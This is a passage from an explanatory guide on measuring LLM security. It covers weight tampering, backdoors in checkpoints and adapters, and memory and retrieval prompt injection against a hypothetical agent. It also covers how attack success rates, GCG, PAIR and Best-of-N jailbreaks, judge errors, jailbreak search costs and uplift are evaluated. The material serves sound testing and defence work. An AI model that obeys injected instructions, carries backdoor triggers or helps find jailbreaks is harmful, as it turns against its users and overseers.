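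Once a model's weights are published, they can no longer be assumed fixed, because no one can stop a person with a copy from changing them. Whoever runs the model can also leave out the filters, as Struppek and colleagues note. People who use a copy on someone else's server still cannot change the weights, so a test that uses only prompts can give useful information about that server, but it cannot support a claim about the model itself. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Meta's reported testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight models, did not include attempts to alter the weights.

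Such changes can take little training. Che and colleagues took versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that researchers had trained to lose hazardous biological knowledge, and fine-tuned them for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. For every removal method that had left the model usable, the fine-tuned model regained more than 30 percentage points on a test of that knowledge. One method, called TAR, resisted nearly all the fine-tuning, but the model it produced struggled to write fluently. An attacker may also be able to download a model that somebody else has already changed. Struppek and colleagues wrote most of their openings with a model of this kind, a publicly available Gemma 3 with its refusals removed.

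Some weights change before the user ever receives them. An attacker can poison the training data, or alter a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, and publish it. Li and colleagues add a third route, the adapter, a small file of weight changes that people download and merge into a model they already have. All three can carry a backdoor, meaning a hidden rule that makes the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger. If $\theta'$ stands for the altered weights, $t$ for the trigger and $y^*$ for the output the attacker wants, then

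$$p_{\theta'}(y \mid x) \approx p_\theta(y \mid x) \ \text{ for ordinary } x, \qquad p_{\theta'}(y^* \mid x) \approx 1 \ \text{ when } x \text{ contains } t.$$

A backdoor attack therefore spans the periods before and after the weights are fixed. Planting the backdoor changes the weights, which the fixed-weights assumption rules out, but using it takes only an input, which the assumption allows. Different people can do the two things, years apart. Someone who emails the agency could set off a backdoor that a stranger put into a checkpoint long before Tern existed. The tester therefore has to ask who could have changed the weights earlier, as well as whether an attacker can change them today. Trying prompts will rarely reveal a backdoor, because the trigger could be any of an enormous number of inputs. Li and colleagues report that triggers in published attacks include single tokens, long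 templates, topics and a change of language.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2 in 332 seconds by changing fewer than six thousand of its 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. The altered model printed a chosen marker word in response to the trigger. On eight ordinary test prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's at every position. Eight prompts are few, and printing a word is far from running an attacker's code, as Tanveer points out.

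A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and a match proves only that the user has the same file as the one behind the published fingerprint. If a malicious publisher supplies both the file and the fingerprint, they will match. Scanning the weights helps somewhat. Tanveer's scanner examined 22 files, five of which had backdoors. It labelled four of the five as backdoored, its highest alert level, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious", so it did not clear any file.

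These attacks don't work equally well on all models. Li and colleagues found that some weight edits that had succeeded on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones. They also tested backdoors that others had reported as transferring almost perfectly between languages, and these failed completely on the models they tried, which had one to four billion parameters.

### Systems that retrain on their users

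Most products keep the same weights for weeks or months, because developers do their training in large blocks before release, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains. At least one company, the code editor maker Cursor, is a clear exception, because it retrains models on what its users do with their output. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes this for the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and reports that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours.

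The weights still do not change during a reply, so the formula $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ holds for each version, but test results go out of date. The stranger in the first Tern threat model had two weeks, which at Composer's fastest pace would include more than sixty versions. An attack that failed on Monday might work on Thursday, or the other way round. A test of such a system should record which version gave each answer, and the developer should run at least a short test before every release. Jackson and colleagues check each version for regressions before releasing it, though the only test they name is CursorBench, their company's own benchmark.

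Users of a system like this also have some influence over its weights. Jackson and colleagues turn users' responses into a reward, the number that training tries to increase. A group of accounts could in principle coordinate their responses to push the model in a direction they chose. Neither Cursor post reports anyone doing this, and each round uses billions of tokens, so a small group should have little effect. But the reward has already caused unwanted behavior without an attacker. At first the team discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so a broken call on a hard task went unpenalized, and training made such calls more common. The team noticed and changed the rule.

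### State outside the weights

A system with fixed weights can behave differently today because of something that happened last week. Suppose Tern keeps notes about the agency's preferences. An outsider's email contains a hidden instruction (a prompt injection), so Tern saves a note that rent queries should go to a new address. The note remains after someone deletes the email, and the software pastes it into $x$ for staff who never saw the email.

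A retrieval index creates the same opening. It is a searchable store of documents from which the software picks passages that seem relevant and adds them to the input. Anyone who can add a document to the store can therefore write part of the input for later users. The effect resembles that of poisoned training data but is easier to fix, because the agency can find and remove the document, whereas no one can delete a single bad example from a file of weights.

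Long conversations are the third case. With 199 earlier turns in its input, a model may respond to a request quite differently than it would at turn 1. This matters more as developers increase the length of input that models can accept. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, some people expect very long inputs to replace weight updates as the way models learn from their work, with perhaps six months of experience held in a single input. If they are right, much of what now requires training would happen in $x$, where an attacker who cannot change the weights can still influence it.

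When testing a system of this kind, a tester can save a copy of the notes and documents and restore it before each trial, so that one trial doesn't affect the next. This makes the success rate repeatable, but it also hides any attack that depends on something stored in an earlier trial. Some trials therefore have to run over several sessions without a reset, and the tester has to log what the system stored and which later replies used it.

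### Testing with stronger attacks than prompts

A tester who has tried a thousand prompts knows how badly the model behaved on those prompts, and the worst input may be one that nobody tried. Che and colleagues suggest attacking the model in ways that go beyond what its users can do, much as engineers design buildings to carry several times their expected load. Let $S(\theta, x)$ be the harm in the model's answer to $x$, and let $N(\theta)$ be all the versions of the model that an evaluator could reach with a small amount of tampering, including the original. Then

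$$\max_{x} S(\theta, x) \;\le\; \max_{\theta' \in N(\theta),\; x} S(\theta', x).$$

An attacker who can change both the weights and the prompt can do at least as much harm as one who can change only the prompt, because they can leave the weights as they are. So if even the tampered versions of the model do little harm, no prompt will do much harm through the original.

The inequality is certain only for true maximums. A real attack is a search that stops early, so experiments are needed to show whether the inequality holds in practice. Che and colleagues tested 65 models that researchers had trained to lose biological knowledge, using five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then ran a prompt attack that most of Che's team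 had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the models.

A prompt-only test can miss knowledge that tampering recovers, as happened with one of the models. The original Llama 3 scored 70% on the multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gets about 25%. After a removal method called representation rerouting, it scored 26%. The removal appears to have worked if the model is tested only with prompts, since the best prompt attack raised the score to just 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

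"64 of 65" overstates the amount of independent evidence, because all 65 models descend from a single model of modest size, and 64 of them are eight snapshots from each of eight training runs. The bound also failed on the original Llama 3, where no one had hidden anything. The best prompt attack on that model scored 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. When Che and colleagues tested refusals instead of lost knowledge, using nine models, fine-tuning still tended to beat prompts, but they found no reliable correlation between the success of the two kinds of attack.

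Tampering is also of limited use as a test of refusals. It defeated every refusal-trained model that Che and colleagues tried, so it barely distinguishes one from another. A developer who keeps the weights private learns little from knowing that someone with the weights could remove the refusals. A successful tampering attack also doesn't prove that some prompt would work, though Schwinn and colleagues found a hint that one might. They used an embedding attack on Llama 2 and asked it to write ordinary text jailbreaks, which worked for 43.6% of requests the model had not seen during the attack. Without the attack, the model generally declined to write any.

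The stronger tests are most useful when they fail to bring back dangerous knowledge that a developer says the model lacks. If a competent team with the weights and a fair budget can't recover it, that is much better evidence than any number of refused prompts. This evidence covers only what is in the weights. A user can still paste a textbook into the prompt, and tampering with the weights would not show whether Tern will forward a tenant's address from the mailbox. The agency can't run these tests because it has no access to Tern's weights, but it can ask the developer whether anyone has run them, and on which version.

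## Measuring how often a model can be made to produce unsafe content

Anyone with an account, like the stranger in the first threat model, can send Tern harmful requests and read the replies without having its weights. To turn this into a test, the tester chooses a set of harmful requests and some attacks that fit the threat model, runs them, has a judge decide which answers count as successes, and reports the success rate with its uncertainty.

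Most studies call the result the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate usually gives the share of requests that got at least one bad answer, not the share of attacks that worked. If a team sends each of 50 requests 100 times and gets one bad answer per request, it will report 100% even though 99% of its attempts failed.

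### Choosing the requests

Researchers can easily pick test requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 requests from a large earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Every request was meant to break a provider's usage policy, but some asked for tips on adult dating apps or how a website's paid subscriptions work. The comparison reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

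A tester can catch much of this by sending every request unchanged before trying an attack. In that earlier comparison, between 31% and 52% of the unchanged requests, depending on the model, got an answer that counted as a success. Rates like these can mean that the model is unsafe or that the requests are ordinary questions.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a July 2026 test of commercial models, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI built two sets of 180 requests, spread evenly over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber harm. One set contains technical requests that are dangerous whatever the stated purpose. A question about getting a gun for a shooting would not qualify, because the attacker could leave out the shooting and ask an ordinary question. Two outside specialists rated each technical request, and they agreed well except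 in chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial uses. The other set states the harmful purpose openly, and no specialist reviewed it. FAR.AI also asked each target model whether a responsible assistant should refuse each request, and the models almost always answered yes or refused to classify it.

Another weakness of a test set containing only harmful requests is that a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of just over a thousand expert-written prompts, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one and reports how often a model refuses the harmless ones.

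### Attacks, by what they need

Gradient search needs a model's weights. The best-known example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe as the first automated jailbreaking method. They published it in July 2023. GCG adds a string of tokens $s$ after a harmful request $q$ and looks for the string that makes the model most likely to start its reply by agreeing. If $y^*$ is that agreeing opening, the aim is

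$$\max_{s} \; p_\theta(y^* \mid q, s)$$

The objective does not include the harmful answer itself. The method depends on the same weakness as prefilling. The search uses the weights to estimate which single-token replacements are promising, tests those, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting strings mostly look like nonsense.

Zou and colleagues were more surprised that prompts they had found on open models often worked when copied into closed products such as ChatGPT. They say nobody fully understood why. About a year later, they still called GCG the state of the art in automated attacks, but Rando and colleagues reported that by early 2025 handwritten attacks did better.

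An attacker who samples repeatedly needs only time and a way to recognise success. Best-of-N, a method from 2024, randomly changes the prompt before each try, which produces more varied answers than resending the same prompt. Resending an unchanged prompt can also be effective. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests a hundred times each to a small Llama 2 model, released in 2023, without any jailbreak and at an ordinary temperature. Under the stricter of two judges, half the requests got at least one harmful answer. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 requests ten times to four current commercial models. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the requests at least once, while each of the other three models answered one or none.

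Human attackers need time and skill, and a success rate describes their work poorly. The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its testers took to get past safeguards. According to a summary of Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, they eventually succeeded on every system they tried. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and for some models the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Hours are easier to compare with a threat model than percentages, though an expert can do more in an hour than a beginner.

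A language model can also write the attacks. In a method called PAIR, one model writes a prompt, then improves it based on the target's response. This requires only the access to the target that a person typing prompts has, plus the cost of running a second model. Both human and automated attackers can also spread a request over several turns. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a security vendor's own test of 15 closed models, found that 2.19% of single-message attacks and 11.16% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 2.74% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message ones, so a tester can't assume that longer attacks are always stronger.

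### What repeated attempts do to a rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

A model that produces unsafe content on 0.5% of attempts looks safe in a test that tries each attack once. But if an attacker makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%.

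The same formula shows why a test in which every attack fails can prove little. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 0.3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

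The stranger attacking Tern has 20,000 queries. To keep the stranger's chance of success below 5%, Tern would have to fail less than about once in 390,000 independent attempts, and showing this would take about 1.2 million trials without a failure. No one is likely to run that test for each kind of harm. If the developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, a stranger with three accounts gets only 30 tries. A failure rate of one in 585 is then low enough, and about 1,750 trials without a failure would support the claim. This relies on the developer noticing every suspicious request, which is a strong assumption.

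The formula applies to one request at a time, and using it on an average across requests can give very wrong results. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of answering any harmful request on each attempt, while another always answers one request in every hundred and never answers the rest. If a tester tries each request once, both models answer 1% of requests on average. After 200 tries per request, the first model will have answered about 87% of the requests at least once, and the second still only 1%.

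Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect in two Llama 2 models. Raising the temperature barely changed the average success rate of a single try, which stayed around 20% except at the highest settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Comparisons between attacks often ignore how many tries each attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. That method could pick the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG had only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on the Vicuna model, an attack that rewrites the request led one that wraps it in nested science fiction by 32 percentage points. When they limited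 both to five answers per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They had also cut the rewriting attack's number of separate searches from five to one, so the answer limit may not explain the whole reversal.

Any attack that gets many tries should have to beat repeating the unmodified request the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, under a slightly different judge. Most of the others scored below 60%.

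Some published figures include the number of tries. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the security company Gray Swan's figures for how often a prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

An attack success rate should come with a confidence interval. If 20 of 50 requests get a harmful answer, the rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 54%. With 360 requests, the same rate has an interval from about 35% to 45%. These intervals account only for chance in which requests were sampled, not for mistakes by the judge or attacks that nobody tried.

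### FAR.AI's test of four commercial models

Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through their developers' APIs in June and July 2026. They had collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and forums, and written software that can combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. The software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand, choosing techniques that tend to work without tailoring any to a particular model.

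Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests and four models would have taken more than two million queries, so the team tested them in stages, separately for each model and domain. A combination first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests from the domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The team ran the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain, and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. A jailbreak that was universal in any one domain counted towards a model's total.

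| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 expert-made | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. But both pools tended to succeed most on the same pairings of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten pairings of these two weaker models with the five domains. A developer with little money could use random search to learn which domain needs work, but not how easily a skilled person would succeed there.

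The results differ by domain as well as by model. Neither pool contained a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5, although the expert's pool had ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models without any universal jailbreak, seem to be protected in different ways. When the team sent the requests unmodified, Anthropic's API blocked every one before Claude Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's API blocked most of the biological and cyber requests but few of the others, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused most of those. The test therefore scores each product as a whole, without a separate score for the model.

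### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 and $278 in the table are simple averages. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying back, they spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one jailbreak and doesn't know in advance which combination will work, so the team also modelled someone who takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and otherwise tests it on 103 requests in all. This attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is

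$$\text{cost} \approx c \,\big[\,8 + \bar{s}\,(103 - 8)\,\big]\, \frac{N}{W}\, R$$

where $c$ is the average price of a query, $\bar{s}$ the share of combinations that survive the quick screen, $N$ the number of combinations in the pool and $W$ the number expected to pass both steps. $R$ is a correction for near-duplicates, since ten variants of one trick are worth less to a searcher than ten different tricks. If a quarter of the combinations survive the screen, one in 16 passes both steps and none are duplicates, the attacker makes about 32 queries per combination and about 500 in total.

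For this attacker, the estimated cost of a search, excluding biology, is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Skipping the quick screen raises the range to $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the screen, the stranger with $500 could afford a search on either model in most domains, but only if the accounts stayed open. The formula does not include the possibility that the developer closes an account partway through.

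When the search finds nothing, $W$ is zero and the formula has no finite answer. The team then sets $W$ to 3, using the rule of three again, and gets about $14,200. At 95% confidence, a random search like theirs would cost at least that much on average. This figure depends on the size of the search and is the same for every model and domain where the search found no universal jailbreak, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. Finding nothing in 1,000 random draws is also consistent with up to 0.3% of the combinations working, which would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million.

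*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) rightly warns that the prices assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices. But it wrongly describes the $58 as enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report requires success in only one domain, and its random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, which, like the $58, is the average spending per jailbreak found. An attacker who wants a single cyber jailbreak would pay $206 under the report's model.

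The test's largest omission is adaptive attacks, which query a model, observe the result and adjust. Timm and colleagues left out these methods, including GCG and an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because each requires a separate search against the live system. Every attack they tested was fixed in advance, including the follow-up messages. They write that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models that scored zero. The figure of over $14,000 does not show how much an attacker who learns from each refusal would have to spend.

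### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini score each answer for how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how many items it contained from a list of harmful details. An answer counted as a success only if it passed the threshold on all three scores. To check this judge, the team's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

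Both errors change the reported rate, and a tester who knows them can work backwards. If $\alpha$ is the true rate, $m$ the share of real successes that the judge misses and $f$ the share of failures that it flags, the expected observed rate is

$$r = (1 - m)\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f}$$

With Timm and colleagues' error rates, an observed rate of 40% is corrected to $(0.40 - 0.023)/(0.764 - 0.023)$, or about 51%. Other error rates give very different corrected values for the same observed rate.

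| Judge and answers | Misses | False alarms | An observed 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, all domains | 23.6% | 2.3% | 51% |
| Timm and colleagues, chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% | 44% |
| Timm and colleagues, biological | 33.3% | 0% | 60% |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | 16.4% | 37.9% | 5% |

The last row comes from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which uses a judge tuned to miss few harmful answers, even if that meant many false alarms. The judge would flag 37.9% of the answers from a perfectly safe model, so an observed rate of 40% is little evidence that a model is unsafe. According to the documentation, the absolute rates should not be treated as precise, and the benchmark instead grades systems against a fixed reference.

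Correcting a measured failure rate for the judge's errors assumes that the judge's error rates hold for the answers being corrected. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge makes a different mix of errors on each system, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

The judge's error rate varies in Timm and colleagues' data. When they sent each request unmodified ten times, Gemini 3.1 Pro received nearly all of the 288 requests outside biology. A judge that flagged 2.3% of safe answers at random would have wrongly flagged at least one answer to about 60 of those requests, but this judge flagged only one request. Evidently it seldom mistakes plain refusals for unsafe answers, and its errors come mostly from the stranger answers that jailbreaks produce. Some of the hand-labelled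 answers also came from older models. The 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no confirmed jailbreak, so nobody knows how many jailbreaks the judge would miss on such models.

The miss rate also depends on how the team drew its sample. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the team took about equal numbers of answers that the judge had accepted and rejected. Of the 206 rejected answers, 58 (28%) were actually jailbreaks. If the judge had rejected 90% of all the original answers, and 28% of those rejections were wrong, it would have missed around 70% of the real jailbreaks, far more than 23.6%. Applying the 28% directly to an observed attack success rate of 40% raises it to about 56%.

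The labels are also uncertain. Five red-teamers who were not subject-matter specialists labelled the answers, and they agreed well with one another. Reviewers then rechecked only the 84 answers on which the judge and a human had disagreed, so the recheck could lower the measured error rates but not raise them. Using the error rates from before the recheck changes the 40% to 54%.

A miss rate this high also makes the 75% threshold stricter. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes for every jailbreak, one that truly worked on 75% of requests would score about 57% and fail, and one that worked on every request would average 76% and barely pass. The count therefore probably leaves out some jailbreaks that meet the definition. Since 385 of the expert's 500 combinations passed against Grok 4.5, the judge probably misses fewer answers when an attack is strong.

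False alarms matter more when an attacker gets many tries and one flagged answer counts as a success. With a false alarm rate of 2.3% per answer, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 90% of requests after 100 independent tries each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the same problem in real comparisons. In one of them, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the probability that a flagged answer was really harmful.

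The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, and any answer containing none of them counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues applied such a list to requests translated into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack appeared to succeed in 96.0% of cases across three models. When a language model checked whether the answers contained specific and convincing harmful information, the figure fell to 2.7%. Of the 50 final answers from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English. The judges also differed in more than strictness. A third judge, a trained classifier, scored the nested science-fiction attack at 0%, while the language model scored it at 37.3%. The study has no human labels, so it can't establish which judge was right.

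### Whether a partial answer counts

Even a judge that makes no mistakes needs a rule for answers that give only part of what the attacker wanted. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how much the results depend on that rule. They sent 250 prompts, once each, to seven open-weight models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The prompts included 50 each of plain requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, attempts to override instructions, and text disguised by codes or misspellings. A judge model then sorted the answers into harmful, partly harmful, refusals and confused replies.

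The attacks succeeded 29.1% of the time when both harmful and partly harmful answers counted as successes, and 2.6% when only harmful answers did. For disguised text, the rates were 62.3% and 7.1%. The ranking of the models also depends on which answers count. Phi-4 has the third-lowest rate when partly harmful answers are included and the second-highest when only harmful answers count, although the latter ranking is based on very few harmful answers (seven out of 250 for Phi-4).

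Niloy and Rahaman disclose that they decided to count partial answers after seeing the results. They also call the headline figure provisional, because nobody had validated the judge and a first check by a non-expert had found much less harm. The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers too. It read only the first 500 characters of each answer. Their second judge, a list of refusal phrases, recognised only straight apostrophes. At least 80 of the 472 successes it counted were refusals with curly apostrophes, and 49 of those came from Llama 3.1. The phrase list gave Llama 3.1 a success rate of 40.8% and Llama 3 a rate of 16.8%, while Phi-4 gave them 18.4% and 17.2%.

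Partial answers should arguably count as successful attacks, because an attacker who gets half of a procedure can ask for the other half or collect fragments from several replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts them as successes. It also uses a judge model with its refusals removed, since an ordinary model may decline to grade harmful text. But a partial answer may be a general paragraph surrounded by warnings, containing only information that an encyclopedia would include. Knowing whether the model refused does not settle whether such a paragraph helps anyone.

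The threat model can determine which figure to report for a particular test. The stranger attacking Tern succeeds only if a chemist judges an answer complete and correct, so partial answers count as failures and a figure like 2.6% is the one to report. Someone studying whether refusal training holds at all has more reason to report the 29.1%. Publishing both takes no extra work and lets readers with a different threat model choose the figure that fits.

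## Judging how much harm an unsafe answer does

Suppose one of the stranger's 20,000 queries works, and the chemist judges Tern's answer complete and correct. This counts as a success in the test, but no member of the public has been harmed. The stranger still needs materials, equipment, somewhere to work and enough skill to follow the instructions, and may already have found much the same text in a library. Kumari similarly notes in *Explained* that a jailbreak doesn't automatically mean somebody has hacked a company or stolen its data. The damage depends on what the model can do, which systems it can reach and what protections surround it. Kumari reports Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique.

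That advice suits an incident that is already over. To grade a jailbreak before anyone misuses it, an evaluator must estimate the consequences. Evaluators usually estimate uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the model's output beyond what other available tools already allow.

### Uplift depends on the baseline

Write $B$ for the tools an attacker already has, such as search engines, textbooks, open models and ordinary hacking software, and $M$ for the jailbroken model. For an attacker $a$,

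$$U_a = \Pr(\text{success} \mid B, M) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid B)$$

The extra harm is roughly the sum of $U_a$ over everyone who would try, multiplied by the damage a success does. An example with invented figures shows why the starting chance matters. An expert might succeed 60% of the time without the model and 75% with it, while a novice goes from 0.1% to 0.4%. The novice's chance quadruples but rises by only 0.3 percentage points, while the expert's rises by a quarter, which is 15 points. If 1,000 novices try for every expert, the model adds on average three successes among the novices and 0.15 for the expert. The balance shifts back toward experts if they choose targets where a success does more damage.

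*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a ladder to illustrate the same idea. Every attacker starts with some rungs in place, AI adds a few more, and the rungs still missing separate the attacker from the harm. An answer can therefore be correct, look dangerous and be new to the attacker, yet still leave them far from able to cause the harm.

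Deciding what belongs in $B$ is harder. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, called this an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The difficult case is another company's model. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. If Grok 4.5 will answer after a cheap search for a jailbreak, jailbreaking a better-protected model for the same answer gives that attacker almost nothing. Each developer could then excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's. One solution is to report uplift both against everything available and against everything except other AI models.

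Some scoring systems don't measure uplift. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, written for a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, defines a score from 0 to 10 as a weighted sum covering how many vendors and models the technique affects, how easily it moves between subjects, and how dangerous the output is. The formula doesn't subtract what the attacker could already get, so a technique that reliably produces material from a public textbook can score close to 10.

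The tester could compare the stranger attacking Tern with a second person who gets the same two weeks and $500, plus a search engine and an open model, but no access to Tern. The chemist would then grade both people's results without knowing whose they were. The report should list the second person's tools and the date, because the same comparison a year later may come out differently.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

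In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Four scores determine the level. Capability gain, or uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes the attacker beyond what scanners, public exploit collections and comparable tools already provide. A jailbreak scores 4, the maximum, if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who must sort through ten suggestions to find the one that works is still supplying the expertise. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique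 works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponization measures how much effort someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily that person could have learned the technique. A trick already posted online gets the maximum score for discoverability, and one that a specialist took months to find and has kept confidential gets zero. A jailbreak can require a lot of skill in hacking and little in prompting language models, or the reverse. Anthropic counts hacking skill under capability gain and prompting skill under ease of weaponization.

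A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad or famous it is. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Raters may raise that level but not lower it. They may do so, for instance, when the developer has no quick fix or when the jailbreak is more harmful in combination with another open one.

Adding the scores makes sense if each one works like a logarithm. Suppose severity is proportional to the product of the gain $g$, the breadth $b$, the ease of use $w$ and the availability $d$. Then

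$$\log(\text{severity}) = \log g + \log b + \log w + \log d + \text{constant}$$

and adding scores amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. A gain of nothing makes the whole product zero, which a sum of small whole numbers would miss. That is a good reason for a separate zero rule, though Anthropic doesn't derive the rule this way and describes the scale only as "logarithmic in spirit".

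Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to identify the flaw in December 2021, when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could find it. The jailbreak rates as serious because it gives the attacker something nobody else has. Jailbreaking a present-day model into finding the same flaw rates CJS-0, because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing.

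A CJS rating can fall without anyone fixing the jailbreak if another company releases a better tool, so each rating needs a date. This sensitivity to other tools is right for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes the scale a poor measure of total danger. If open models became excellent at hacking hospitals, the ratings of many jailbreaks of commercial models would drop to zero while hospitals became less safe.

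### The Frontier Model Forum's version

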